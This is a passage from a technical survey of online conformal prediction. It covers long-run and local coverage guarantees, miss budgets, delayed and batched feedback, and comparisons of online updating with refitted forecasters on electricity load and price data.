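The version with resets had the steadiest thresholds, but its coverage was 1.5 points below target. Its reset rule is also crude. With perfectly calibrated 90% intervals, 30 hits in a row occur by chance about every 226 steps, so the step size rarely gets very small. But ten misses in a row take about 2,000 steps to appear, even if coverage has dropped to 50%.

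### The cost of a strict long-run rule

A smaller β gives more accurate instantaneous coverage on stable data but a weaker long-run guarantee. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out the best tradeoff any method can achieve, including methods that do not use a threshold update. They require the number of misses up to time T to stay within κT^(1−β) of αT, where κ is a constant, on every possible stream and at every T. Long-run coverage is then within κT^(−β) of its target.

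They measure cost by disagreement with an ideal forecaster on stable data. A disagreement is an outcome that lies inside one forecaster's interval and outside the other's. For the best method that obeys the rule, the expected number of disagreements in the worst case grows as

T^max(1/2, β).

The rule does not change the growth rate for β up to 1/2. Above 1/2, a stricter rule forces more disagreements with the ideal forecaster, and at β = 1 the method disagrees on a fixed share of steps indefinitely.

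The formula combines two sources of error. One arises because any method has to learn the right threshold from past scores. After t observations, the instantaneous coverage of split conformal prediction is off by order 1/√t, and these errors add up to order √T. No method can avoid this error, even without a long-run rule.

The other drawback comes from the rule itself. An ideal forecaster's misses are random, so their number varies by about √(α(1 − α)T), which is 300 misses when α = 0.1 and T is a million steps. If the rule allows a surplus of only 126, the ideal forecaster will usually violate it, so a method that satisfies the rule must differ from the ideal forecaster.

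We can roughly estimate how often the method has to intervene by treating the surplus as a random walk between two boundaries W apart. The walk spends a share of order 1/W of its time next to a boundary, where the method intervenes, so there are about T/W interventions over T steps. Since W is of order T^(1−β), the number of interventions is of order T^β.

The table applies the formulas to a million steps with κ = 2. The last two columns leave out constant factors, so their values are useful for comparison but are not actual counts.

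| β | Largest permitted surplus | Disagreements, best method | Disagreements, threshold update with shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 31,700 | 1,000 | 7,900 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 0.7 | 126 | 15,800 | 125,900 |

Gui and colleagues reach the best rate by truncating split conformal prediction:

1. Compute the usual interval from all past scores.
2. If a miss would push the surplus above its upper limit, issue an infinite interval instead.
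3. If a hit would push the surplus below its lower limit, issue an empty interval instead.
4. In all other cases, issue the usual interval unchanged.

The method keeps storing every score, including those from steps where it intervened. With κ = 2 and β = 0.5, the limit after 100 steps is 20 surplus misses. If the surplus is 19.5, a miss would raise it to 20.4, so the method makes the next interval infinite. If the surplus is 15, it does not intervene.

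The threshold update does worse because it adjusts after every outcome, even when the surplus is far from its limit. Its threshold fluctuates around the right value by an amount of order √η_t, and these fluctuations cause disagreements. With β = 0.5 and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the step size after 10,000 steps is 0.01, and instantaneous coverage is typically off by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a threshold taken from the 10,000 stored scores.

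Gui and colleagues confirmed the difference in 500 simulated streams of 250,000 steps. They gave both methods the same long-run guarantee, and disagreements grew faster for the threshold update at β = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In a separate test with the stricter κ = 0.5, truncation at β = 0.3 caused almost no loss in performance.

However, counting disagreements ignores the width of the intervals. An infinite interval gives the user no information, yet it disagrees with the ideal interval only when the ideal one misses the outcome, which happens one time in ten. Gui and colleagues leave a comparison based on interval size to future work.

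### A miss budget that may never be exceeded

*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) measures how much wider prediction intervals must be if the number of misses after t outcomes can never exceed αt, on any stream. In one of Liu's examples, every miss on an inspection line needs an immediate correction, and the budget pays for one more correction every ten parts. Money that arrives later cannot pay for a correction now, so good average coverage at the end of the year does not help.

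Liu defines the extra width as the total width of the intervals minus the total width for an ideal forecaster that has 90% coverage and no budget. With α = 0.1, the first nine intervals must contain every possible outcome, so the extra width is finite only if the outcomes have a limited range. The smallest possible extra width on stable data depends on when it is measured.

| What is measured | Growth of the smallest possible cost | Value of the formula at T = 1,000,000 |
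|---|---|---|
| Average extra width at one end time, announced in advance | log T | 14 |
| Largest average extra width at any time up to T | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| Extra width at the worst moment of each run, averaged over runs | √T | 1,000 |

If the end time is known, the method can use its whole budget by then. Liu's algorithm lists every sequence of hits and misses that never exceeds the budget and ends with none of it left. It then sets the probability of a miss to the share of the sequences still possible in which a miss comes next.

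For 20 outcomes and α = 0.1, the budget allows no miss before step 10, one from step 10 and two in total at step 20. The method uses up this budget, so the first miss falls on one of steps 10 to 19 and the second on step 20. The probability of a miss is 1/10 at step 10, then 1/9 at step 11 if no miss has occurred, then 1/8, and so on. At step 20 the interval is always empty, which guarantees the second miss. The total width is small at the end, but it would have looked much worse if measured halfway.

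To keep the extra width small at every time, the method has to hold some of the budget in reserve. Suppose the unused budget can vary between 0 and L misses. The reserve adds total width in proportion to L. To stay within this range, the method also has to move the miss probability away from α, by about 1/L on average. Liu assumes that the best achievable width is a smooth, curved function of the miss probability. The effects of small deviations up and down then nearly cancel, leaving extra width of order 1/L² per step. Over T steps, the total extra width is L + T/L² apart from constants, which is smallest when L is of order T^(1/3). Liu's algorithm keeps the unused budget below 4 + t^(1/3), rounded up, and doesn't need to know when the stream will end.

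The last measure is larger because, in some runs, more outcomes than expected fall outside the intervals by chance, and the method has to issue wider intervals for a while to stay within the allowed number of misses. This effect is of order √T. Lucky and unlucky runs cancel out in an average taken at a fixed time, but not when each run is measured at its own worst time.

All three amounts of extra width are tiny per step. In a simulation with 16,380 steps and outcomes between 0 and 1, the algorithm with a reserve added a total of 18.9, about 0.13% of the ideal forecaster's total width. The best possible policy for that number of steps would have added about 5.7, so the algorithm was not close to optimal even though its extra width grows at the optimal rate.

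Liu also tested the methods on real data, using California house prices and two kinds of model. Plain ACI exceeded the budget in every run, by up to 12 misses. Adding a guard, which issues the widest possible interval whenever another miss would break the budget, removed every violation and lengthened the intervals by 2.9% for one model and 4.1% for the other. The algorithm with a reserve gave intervals 1.3% and 1.8% shorter than those from guarded ACI.

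These small penalties are consistent with Gui and colleagues' result that a constant limit on the surplus forces departures from the ideal on a fixed share of steps. Their limit applies in both directions, whereas Liu's budget only limits misses and lets unused budget grow. Gui and colleagues show that when the two directions have different limits, the looser one determines the growth rate, so leaving one direction unlimited avoids most of the penalty.

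### The missing theory for drifting data

Truncation and Liu's algorithms stay within their limits on misses on every stream, including drifting ones, but their low costs are proved only for stable data. These upper bounds on cost don't carry over to methods built for drift. The lower bounds do, because such methods must also handle stable streams.

For example, suppose truncated split conformal prediction with κ = 2 and β = 0.5 has run for 10,000 stable steps when the noise doubles. The 90% intervals now miss about 40% of outcomes, and the 10,000 old scores keep the threshold nearly unchanged. The rule allows about 200 misses beyond the expected 10%, and this allowance runs out after roughly 700 steps. After that, about seven in ten intervals have to be infinite until the stored scores reflect the new noise level. Long-run coverage stays within its limit throughout, but the intervals are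 too narrow at first and mostly useless afterwards.

Liu shows that restarting the algorithm for each of N stable periods gives an average extra width of order N^(2/3) × T^(1/3), compared with the best width in each period. The restart times have to be fixed in advance, which is rarely possible. Liang and colleagues proved optimal rates for abrupt and gradual change that don't require knowing the changes in advance, but their method has no long-run coverage guarantee that holds on every stream.

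Truncation works on top of any interval method, so an obvious next step is to apply it to DriftOCP, which resets its threshold when it detects drift, instead of to split conformal prediction. Neither group tested this combination, and Gui and colleagues list accurate instantaneous coverage under drift, together with a long-run rule, as an open problem.

### Coverage over a single day

Many users care more about coverage over the next day than over the long run. *Local Matters* describes a wind power forecaster, an LSTM (a type of recurrent neural network) that produces quantile forecasts without an online correction. Its forecasts covered 90.2% of 1,000 future outcomes, but only 54.7% of the outcomes in selected 24-hour windows.

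Choosing the windows afterwards exaggerates the failure. Even with an ideal forecaster, the worst of 41 separate days would typically have six misses, or 75% coverage. Days as bad as the selected ones must also have been few. The stream contained 98 misses, and a day with 54.7% coverage has about 11, so nine such days would account for every miss. The 54.7% figure describes the worst stretches, and coverage during the rest of the stream must have been above 90%.

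Selection does not explain everything. If misses were independent, the probability of 11 or more on a given day would be about 7 in a million. The misses must have clustered, as they do when the noise rises or the model goes out of date.

ACI corrects for such clusters slowly if its step size is small. With the step size of 0.001 used in the experiments, a day with ten misses raises the threshold only from the 90% quantile of past scores to about the 90.8% quantile.

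*Local Matters* proposes locally adaptive conformal inference (LACI), which changes how past misses count:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − weighted share of past misses).

The weight of each past step is the product of two factors, rescaled so that all weights add up to 1. The first factor falls by 5% with each later step. The second is the local shortfall at that step, which is how far coverage over the latest 24 steps was below 90%, or zero if coverage was at least 90%. A miss when 15 of the last 24 outcomes were covered gets 11 times the weight of an equally old miss when 21 were covered.

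The tests used nine energy data sets (six on wind power, two on solar and one on hydropower). The table gives averages for the LSTM forecaster. For comparison, the last two rows show the results an ideal forecaster with independent misses would get if it aimed for 90% or 93% coverage.

| Method | Overall coverage | 24-step windows with at least 90% coverage | Average local shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
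| ACI | 89.7% | 61% | 4.2 points |
| DtACI | 90.0% | 59% | 3.6 points |
| AgACI | 90.2% | 60% | 3.7 points |
| LACI | 92.6% | 72% | 2.8 points |
| Ideal forecaster at 90% | 90% | 56% | 2.5 points |
| Ideal forecaster at 93% | 93% | 77% | 1.1 points |

ACI's 61% is higher than the 56% an ideal forecaster would reach, although *Local Matters* treats it as poor local performance. The average shortfall is more informative, and ACI's is clearly larger than the ideal forecaster's because its misses cluster in fewer, worse windows.

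LACI improves both local measures but also covers more outcomes overall. With the LSTM, its intervals were wider than ACI's on every data set, by 11% to 13% on five of them and by 57% on one of the solar plants. Going from 90% to 93% coverage would by itself make an interval for normal errors 10% wider. The paper does not compare LACI with ACI at a 93% target, which would be a fair test. Two other kinds of neural network gave similar results, with coverage again mostly around 93%.

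The extra coverage probably comes from the weights. A step has a local shortfall only if several misses occurred at or shortly before it, so weighting by shortfall overstates the miss rate. If misses are independent and occur at exactly the 10% target rate, the weighted rate is about 19%. LACI therefore tends to widen its intervals even when coverage is on target. *Local Matters* proves that long-run coverage reaches its target for a version of ACI that weights misses only by age, but it proves no such result for LACI.

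The benefit is clearer after an abrupt change. In a simulated stream, the noise rose sharply three times. Over the 180 steps after each rise, ACI covered 70% to 72% of outcomes and LACI covered 85.6%. ACI's intervals averaged 0.37, 0.49 and 0.56 wide after the three rises, and LACI's averaged 0.51, 0.67 and 0.70. LACI's extra width was needed, since a correct 90% interval for the new noise would have been 0.56, 0.69 and 0.76 wide.

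A larger step size may provide some of this gain without a new method. In *Local Matters*, raising ACI's step size from 0.001 to 0.016 on the energy data reduced the average local shortfall at the time of a miss from 11 to 7 points.

The paper also puts the results in money terms, charging €200 per unit of local shortfall and €0.10 per unit of interval width. LACI had the lowest cost on all six wind data sets, while DtACI did better on hydropower and on the one solar plant. These prices strongly favour coverage on some of the data. At two wind farms near Beijing, intervals were only 0.2 to 0.33 units wide, so width cost about three cents or less per step, compared with €2 to €8 for the shortfall. A method could therefore make its intervals several times wider and still appear cheaper by reducing the shortfall.

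## Outcomes that arrive late or in batches

The guarantees so far assume that each outcome arrives before the next interval is due. Hourly forecasts made 24 hours ahead break this assumption. An interval issued at noon today for noon tomorrow cannot be checked until noon tomorrow, and by then the forecaster has issued 23 more. The newest available error therefore comes from a forecast that is at least a day old.

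If the noise doubles at midnight, a 90% interval with the old width covers about 59% of outcomes, so about ten of the next 24 fall outside. All 24 intervals were issued before midnight, so no rule that learns only from past errors can prevent those misses.

Outcomes can also arrive in batches, as when a utility reads its meters once a day and learns 24 hourly values at once. Gibbs and Candès listed both cases as an open problem when they introduced ACI in 2021.

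### Tests that use the future by mistake

In a test on historical data, every outcome is already in the file, so a program can easily update on values that a live forecaster would not yet know. Typically, a network forecasts the next 24 hours, and the program compares the forecast with all 24 outcomes, updates the network and moves forward by one hour. The network has then already trained on 23 of the 24 hours in its next forecast.

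Rico, Raghavan and Jayavelu (2024), in *Incremental Multistep Forecasting of Battery Degradation Using Pseudo Targets*, found this error in the implementation of FSNet, a well-known network for online forecasting. The error makes online updating look better in tests than it would be in operation. The apparent advantage grows with the lead time (the number of steps between forecast and outcome) because more future data leaks in.

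For hourly forecasts 24 hours ahead, the correct order at hour t is:

1. The outcome for hour t arrives.
2. The method compares it with the interval that it issued at hour t − 24, using the bounds recorded then.
3. It updates the model or the threshold from this result and earlier ones only.
4. It issues and records the interval for hour t + 24.

Stored scores must follow the same rule. A window of the latest 500 scores ends with the forecast issued 24 hours ago, because newer forecasts have no scores yet.

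### Adding up a batch or averaging it

The threshold update extends to batches of m outcomes if the threshold moves by η times the sum of (miss − α) over the batch. The surplus of misses still equals the threshold's net change divided by η, as in the proof for single outcomes, but the threshold can now move further outside the range of the scores. From just below the largest possible score B, a batch of m misses lifts it by ηm(1 − α). At the other end, a batch of hits takes it at most ηmα below zero. The net change is therefore at most B + ηm, and the surplus is at most

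B/η + m.

With B = 1, η = 0.05 and m = 24, the bound is 44 misses, or 4.4 percentage points over 1,000 steps, compared with 21 misses for single outcomes.

Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, prove a more general version in which each outcome has its own delay. If at most d further forecasts go out before an outcome arrives, the bound is B/η + d + 1. Hourly forecasts 24 hours ahead have d = 23, which again gives 44 misses. The delay allows extra misses because, when a miss lifts the threshold above every possible score, the 23 intervals issued after the one that missed are still waiting for their outcomes, and each can miss and raise the threshold further.

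That overshoot can be large. With α = 0.1, a day of 24 misses raises the threshold by 24 × 0.045 = 1.08, more than the whole range of the scores. A day of 24 hits lowers it by only 0.12, so the intervals take nine such days to return to their old width.

Averaging over the batch instead of summing is equivalent to dividing the step size by m. The table compares the two for daily batches of 24, assuming independent scores with a density of 1 near the right threshold. The noise figures extend the earlier calculation for single outcomes. They are rough for the first row, where the threshold often moves so far that the miss rate can't change in proportion.

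| Rule | Share of a small gap closed per day | Typical error from noise | Largest possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, η = 0.05 | 120% | 7.5 points | 44 misses |
| Sum, η = 0.01 | 24% | 2.3 points | 124 misses |
| Average, η = 0.05 | 5% | 1.0 point | 504 misses |

The first rule overshoots even a small gap by a fifth. The last is steady but takes about two weeks to halve the gap, and its bound is almost uninformative over 1,000 steps. A step size chosen for single outcomes is therefore too large when batches are summed and too small when they are averaged.

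Averaging also changes what the guarantee covers when batches differ in size. Suppose batches of one outcome alternate with batches of 23, the single outcomes never miss, and the large batches miss 20% of the time. The average of the batch miss rates is 10%, so the threshold stays where it is, but 19% of all outcomes fall outside their intervals. Summing avoids this because it counts every outcome equally.

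Coverage within each batch is harder to guarantee. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, which labels cell types batch by batch, bounds the deviation of individual batches but notes that the bound is informative only if the batches are not too small. A batch of eight outcomes cannot have a miss rate of exactly 10%, because each miss adds 12.5 percentage points.

### One threshold or one for each hour

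Another way to handle a delay is to run several copies of a method in rotation. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes this for observations that arrive up to n rounds late. With n = 24, the first copy handles steps 1, 25, 49 and so on, the second handles steps 2, 26, 50 and so on, and each receives its last outcome before its next turn. The usual guarantees then apply to every copy, but each copy learns from only one outcome in 24. The regret of that paper's method grows like T^(2/3), so the split multiplies the regret bound by the cube root of n, about 2.9 here.

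ACI with a lead time of τ steps can have the same structure, as El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show. Their update is

α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t).

The working level for a new forecast starts from the level used for the interval whose outcome has just arrived, not from the most recent level. With hourly data and τ = 24, each hour of the day therefore has its own working level, and misses at 3 p.m. don't change the level used at 3 a.m. This could suit solar power forecasts, whose errors depend on the hour.

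The drawback is a much weaker guarantee, because El Halabi and Brandt's bound is τ times the bound for ordinary ACI. With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound rises from 181 surplus misses to 4,344, and guaranteeing coverage within one percentage point of the target takes almost 50 years of hourly data. If all forecasts shared one level that moved whenever an outcome arrived, Wang and Simeone's argument would give a bound of about 204 surplus misses. El Halabi and Brandt's experiments don't include a shared level, so they don't show which approach works better on real errors.

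Ding and colleagues use a shared update in MultiQT, their method for keeping several quantile levels in order. Their coverage bound contains a term that grows with 2D + 1, where D is the number of further forecasts issued before the outcome of the first arrives. For weekly forecasts four weeks ahead, D is 3, so the term is seven times as large as for one-week-ahead forecasts. It still shrinks as the stream gets longer. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) covers outcomes that arrive at irregular times, at most D rounds late, with one update for each arrival. Some terms in its guarantees grow by a factor of D. The experiments all use D = 1, so the result for larger D is only theoretical.

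Long-run coverage with delayed or batched outcomes is thus a solved problem, provided that every outcome eventually arrives. Outcomes that never arrive need a further correction. If each outcome is seen immediately with known probability p and otherwise never, a method can weight every observed result by 1/p. Wang and Simeone show that the expected surplus is then at most B/η + 1/p, or 24 misses for η = 0.05 and p = 0.25. Their argument requires the chance of seeing an outcome to be unrelated to the outcome. A meter that fails during demand peaks violates this condition, and the weights can't correct the resulting error.

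Sometimes a user can follow only a limited number of pending forecasts, for example when a clinic can call back only some of its patients. Wang and Simeone's method follows a random selection and weights the results to account for that selection. They tested it on outlining tumours in medical images, where feedback took 32 rounds on average. When only one case could be followed at a time, always choosing the newest almost never produced feedback, and the share of tumour pixels missed stayed close to 100%. With random selection, the share moved towards the 10% target, and it did so faster when more cases could be followed.

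### Whether a day-old error is still informative

A delay of ten steps matters little if errors stay similar for hundreds of steps, but a great deal if they change within five. El Halabi and Brandt express this as a delay-to-memory ratio, the lead time τ divided by a memory length L. If each error is φ times the previous one plus fresh noise, L is −1/log φ, the number of steps after which the correlation between errors falls to about 0.37. For φ = 0.95 the memory length is 19.5 steps, so a lead time of 20 gives a ratio of about 1. For φ = 0.99 it is 99.5 steps, so the same lead time gives a ratio of 0.2, and errors 20 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.82.

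They simulated the errors directly, without a forecasting model, in streams of 7,000 steps with a 90% target and lead times from 1 to 40. For each setting they chose the step size in hindsight, looking for a low interval score with coverage of at least 89%, so the results are somewhat better than a user could expect.

With independent errors, the lead time made no difference, and larger step sizes only worsened the interval score, which rose from about 4.15 at γ = 0.001 to 4.43 at γ = 0.128. With strongly persistent errors (φ = 0.99), the score one step ahead was about 2.3, although coverage was only 83% to 86%. The gain disappeared once the lead time reached the memory length, and from about that point the best step size was usually close to the smallest tested.

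To test the ratio, El Halabi and Brandt measured the spread in scores across streams with different memory lengths, first at the same lead time and then at the same ratio. At the same ratio, the spread was 79% smaller when errors were persistent, 46% smaller when only the volatility persisted, and 9% to 27% smaller when streams switched at random between two regimes.

The ratio was more useful for deciding whether to scale intervals by the current volatility. Scaling generally helped while the lead time was shorter than the memory of the volatility. In the streams with the most persistent volatility, scaling started to do harm at a ratio of about 1, because the volatility had changed by the time the outcome arrived.

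After abrupt shifts, longer lead times generally produced deeper drops in coverage, but recovery did not always take longer. When the mean jumped by four standard deviations, coverage recovered in 131 steps with a lead time of 5 and in 114 with a lead time of 40. El Halabi and Brandt suggest that the larger step sizes chosen for the longest lead times partly made up for the delay. The recovery measure also averages coverage over 100 steps, so a burst of misses stays in the average for that long whatever the method does.

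Their theory and simulations seem to conflict on how the step size should change with lead time. The bound on instantaneous coverage is Gibbs and Candès's bound with the shift over one step replaced by the shift over τ steps. If the right working level drifts steadily by 0.0005 per step, the step size that minimises the bound rises from 0.032 for one step ahead to 0.155 for 24 steps ahead. In the simulations with persistent errors, however, smaller steps worked better at longer lead times. The difference arises because a day-old error still shows which way to adjust the level under steady drift, whereas a disturbance that fades within a few hours is over before the method can respond.

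The remaining part of the 2021 problem is choosing the step size without knowing which kind of change is coming. El Halabi and Brandt suggest combining delayed ACI with methods that weight several step sizes, such as AgACI, but do not test this. The weights would also have to be computed from old errors.

### Delayed gradients for multi-step models

A neural forecaster that predicts 24 steps ahead has the same problem when it updates its own parameters. The usual solution is a delayed gradient step, which stores the features and outputs behind each forecast, computes the gradient of the loss when the outcomes arrive, and applies it to the current parameters. After a jump in the data, the parameters are updated 24 times in the same direction before the outcome arrives for the first forecast that reflects the jump. For a 95% quantile with only an intercept, these updates add up to 22.8 times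 the step size.

Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment*, try to reduce the lag with ADAPT-Z. A small network takes the forecaster's current features and recent gradients, and computes a correction to the features before the forecaster turns them into a forecast. Because the features are current, the correction can depend on present conditions even though the gradients are old. The small network continues to train during operation through delayed gradient steps.

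On 13 data sets, with three forecasters and lead times of 12, 24 and 48 steps, ADAPT-Z's mean squared error was 1% to 13% below that of the frozen forecasters. A plain delayed gradient step on the features came second on many data sets. Huang and colleagues also trained the small network on the full training data and then froze all parameters. On one road traffic data set (PEMS04), this gave an error of 0.1196, compared with 0.1192 with continued updates and 0.1397 for the original forecaster, so most of the gain there came from learning in advance how to respond to recent gradients.

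Rico and colleagues train their network on estimates of the missing outcomes instead of waiting for them. The network forecasts a battery's capacity over the next 30 charging cycles. After each cycle, the method fits a straight line to the last ten readings and extends it, capping the slope at zero because batteries lose capacity as they age. The network then trains on the one new reading and on points along the extended line, called pseudo-targets. The root mean squared error was 0.002 on batteries that aged smoothly and 0.016 on those whose capacity sometimes recovered for a while, which a straight line cannot anticipate.

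Both groups tested only point forecasts. Training quantile forecasts on pseudo-targets would pull the 5% and 95% forecasts together until the interval had almost no width, because points on a fitted line contain no noise and the pinball loss at every quantile level is smallest on the line. Adding random errors to the pseudo-targets would prevent this, but the intervals would then be only as wide as the errors the user chose to add.

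## Online updating compared with offline-trained forecasters

How well online updating compares with offline forecasting depends heavily on the offline forecaster. A frozen model is usually the easiest to beat. A periodically refitted model and a frozen model whose intervals are corrected over time are both harder to beat. The newest alternative is a large neural network pretrained on many unrelated time series, which can forecast a new series without further training.

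The strength of a refitted model depends on the length of its training window as well as on how often it is refitted, and the window can matter more. Suppose demand rises by 0.1 megawatts a day and a model always forecasts the average of its training window. If we refit it every day on the past year, its forecasts are about 18 megawatts too low, because the observations in the window are half a year old on average. If we refit it only once a month, but on the past month alone, its forecasts are between 1.5 and 4.5 megawatts too low.

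In the data-centre test by Yao and colleagues, the hourly correction improved the interval score of frozen boosted trees, but not that of a neural network with recent inputs. They also tested a persistence forecast, which repeats the latest value and takes its quantiles from past errors. For forecasts up to 24 hours ahead, its interval score was 21.95, better than the 25.91 of the uncorrected trees. Since such a simple forecast beat these trees, beating them is weak evidence that a method forecasts well.

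### Load in British regions and US cities

*Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues, 2023) compares frozen and updated quantile forecasts for 14 British regions and seven large US cities. The frozen forecaster uses a generalised additive model to forecast the mean load as a sum of effects, mostly smooth curves, of inputs such as temperature, time of year and a long-term trend. It then forecasts the quantiles of that model's errors with quantile regressions and adds them to the mean forecast to get quantile forecasts of the load.

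The online version updates both parts:

1. A Kalman filter updates the mean forecast by changing the weight of each curve, while the curves keep their shapes.
2. Subgradient steps on the pinball loss, with a constant step size, update the quantile regressions.
3. An aggregation rule runs the quantile update with nine step sizes, from 10⁻⁸ to 1, and averages the resulting forecasts.

A Kalman filter assumes that the true coefficients move a little at random at every step. It sets the size of its corrections by comparing this movement with the noise in the outcomes. Suppose a model has only an intercept, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, and the true level typically moves by 1 megawatt per step. The filter eventually corrects about 9.5% of each error, so it moves the forecast by about 1 megawatt after an error of 10 megawatts and by 9.5 after an error of 100. A pinball update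 would move the forecast equally far in both cases. If the filter assumes that the coefficients never move, its corrections shrink towards zero as data accumulate.

The aggregation rule, Bernstein online aggregation, lowers the weight of a step size when its forecasts do worse than the combined forecast, or when their performance relative to the combined forecast fluctuates strongly. It computes separate weights for each quantile level. AgACI applies the same idea to the step sizes of ACI.

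The British data are half-hourly net load, which is consumption minus the output of local generation such as wind and solar. Outcomes arrive a day late, and the frozen model's training data end in December 2018. The US data are daily load, with no delay. The error measure sums pinball losses over the quantile levels and scales the total so that predicting the test period's average load at every quantile level would score about 1. Lower scores are better.

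| Mean forecast | Quantiles of the errors | Britain 2019 | Britain 2020 | Britain 2021 | US 2020 | US 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.454 | 0.319 | 0.539 |
| Updated | Normal distribution from the filter | 0.212 | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.122 | 0.123 |
| Updated | Frozen | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.391 |
| Frozen | Updated | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.097 |
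| Updated | Updated | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

In Britain, updating both parts reduced the error by 13% in 2019 and by 54% in 2021. The updated forecaster's error hardly changed over the three years, so the gap grew almost entirely because the frozen model got worse. The test period includes the coronavirus crisis, and the frozen model also had to extend its long-term trend further beyond its training data each year.

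Updating either part alone was nearly enough in Britain. The quantile regressions use inputs such as the mean forecast, the temperature and the time of day, so updating them can also shift and rescale the whole forecast, which a single moving threshold cannot do.

In the US cities, updating the mean while freezing the quantile regressions worked poorly. In 2021 this combination had an error of 0.391, three times that of the simple normal distribution around the same mean forecast. One likely reason is that the regressions' inputs include the estimated effect of the passage of time, which moves beyond the range of the training data. De Vilmarest and colleagues suggest that the crisis changed daily life more in big cities.

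Updating also made up for missing inputs. Removing the installed wind and solar capacity from the British model raised the frozen forecaster's probabilistic error in 2019 by more than 10%. The error with the Kalman filter barely changed, because the filter could learn the growth in capacity from the outcomes. A frozen model with poor inputs is therefore a particularly weak baseline.

### The step size in the same test

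The next table shows what happened when the mean forecast stayed frozen and every quantile regression used the same step size.

| Step size | Britain 2019 | Britain 2020 | Britain 2021 | US 2020 | US 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.454 | 0.319 | 0.539 |
| 0.0001 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.232 | 0.157 |
| 0.001 | 0.218 | 0.270 | 0.293 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
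| 0.01 | 0.207 | 0.221 | 0.218 | 0.109 | 0.196 |
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.293 | 0.612 | 1.75 |
| Aggregation of nine step sizes | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.097 |

A step size of 0.1 was worse than no updating in Britain in 2019 and in both US years. Its error of 1.75 in 2021 was also worse than the error from always forecasting the average load. The effect of one update on the forecast is proportional to the sum of the squared inputs. The US quantile regressions have 12 inputs, and any that drift outside their training range increase this effect. This may explain why the same step size did much less damage in Britain.

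The best fixed step size for the US cities was 0.01 in 2020 and 0.001 in 2021. Using 0.01 again in 2021 would have made the error 80% higher than using 0.001. Aggregation beat every fixed step size in all five columns. It has an advantage because it can use different step sizes for different quantile levels and change them during the year.

### Daily refits of the mean, but not of the quantiles

For the mean forecast, de Vilmarest and colleagues also tested refitting the model periodically on all the data so far. The table gives the root mean squared error, scaled so that always forecasting the test period's average would score 1.

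| Mean forecast | Britain 2019 | Britain 2020 | Britain 2021 | US 2020 | US 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.356 | 0.485 | 0.635 | 0.407 | 0.666 |
| Refitted yearly | same as frozen | 0.407 | 0.387 | not tested | not tested |
| Refitted daily | 0.338 | 0.370 | 0.377 | 0.223 | 0.214 |
| Kalman filter, constant coefficients | 0.337 | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.206 | 0.204 |
| Kalman filter, moving coefficients | 0.324 | 0.328 | 0.332 | 0.194 | 0.198 |

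The filter with moving coefficients reduced the error by 48% in Britain in 2021 and by 70% in the US compared with the frozen model, and by 12% and 7% compared with daily refits. Refitting once a year recovered about four fifths of the gain in Britain in 2021, but only half of it in 2020, when the pandemic began after the refit. In the US cities in 2021, the frozen model did worse than repeating the previous day's load, which had an error of 0.464.

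In Britain, the filter with constant coefficients was almost exactly as accurate as daily refitting, and both weight old and new data about equally. The remaining advantage of the filter with moving coefficients therefore comes from forgetting old data, not from updating more often. The paper does not include daily refits on a moving window or with more weight on recent data, which would have been a harder test. In Chrétien and colleagues' linear experiments, the model's forgetting of old data also accounted for most of the differences.

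The paper does not compare the online quantile forecasts with forecasts from quantile regressions re-estimated every day. It notes only that daily re-estimation would take much more computation than the online updates. The 54% and 83% reductions in probabilistic error in 2021 are therefore relative to a frozen model.

The paper reports mean absolute errors for daily refits, which allow a rough estimate of their probabilistic error. The filter with moving coefficients had a mean absolute error 16% below that of daily refits in Britain in 2021, and 10% below in the US cities. If the probabilistic error changes in proportion, daily refits of both parts would have scored about 0.25 in Britain and 0.105 in the US, compared with 0.209 and 0.094 for online updating. This assumes that refitted quantile regressions would be as well calibrated as the updated ones.

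### Refits that start from yesterday's network

A warm start is a compromise between a small update and a full refit of a neural network. Training begins from the previous day's parameters instead of random ones and uses a window of recent data. El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested this on day-ahead electricity prices in Germany and Spain. The first training run makes 60 passes over its window, and each later daily run makes only 10, with its own window length, step size and penalties on large parameters.

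The test covers point forecasts, not prediction intervals. The network minimises the absolute error, which is twice the pinball loss at the 50% level, so it forecasts the median price. The table shows the results for Germany over 730 days from January 2023.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error (€/MWh) | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Network with warm start | 12.39 | 39 seconds |
| Same network, random start every day | 12.78 | 278 seconds |
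| Standard deep network, refitted daily | 13.95 | about 4.5 hours |
| Standard linear model, refitted daily | 16.16 | 1.5 to 2 hours |

The warm-started network's error is 11% lower than the standard deep network's, but only 3% lower than that of the same network without warm starts, so most of the improvement comes from the network's design and tuning. El Mahtout and Ziel tuned their own networks on two years of prices with daily updates, while the standard network was tuned on 42 weeks with a single training run per setting.

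Updating on the latest day alone gave an error of 27, more than twice as high, but took less than 4 seconds for the whole test. Each day has 24 prices, but they depend on the same weather and fuel costs, and the network has to fit many parameters. A 95% quantile would probably need an even longer window, because tail outcomes are scarce.

Another test covered three years, including the European energy crisis. The warm-started network's error was 6% below that of the best standard model before the crisis, 17% below during it and 25% below in the year after. The standard models trained on at most the past year of data, so crisis prices were probably still distorting their forecasts long after prices had fallen.

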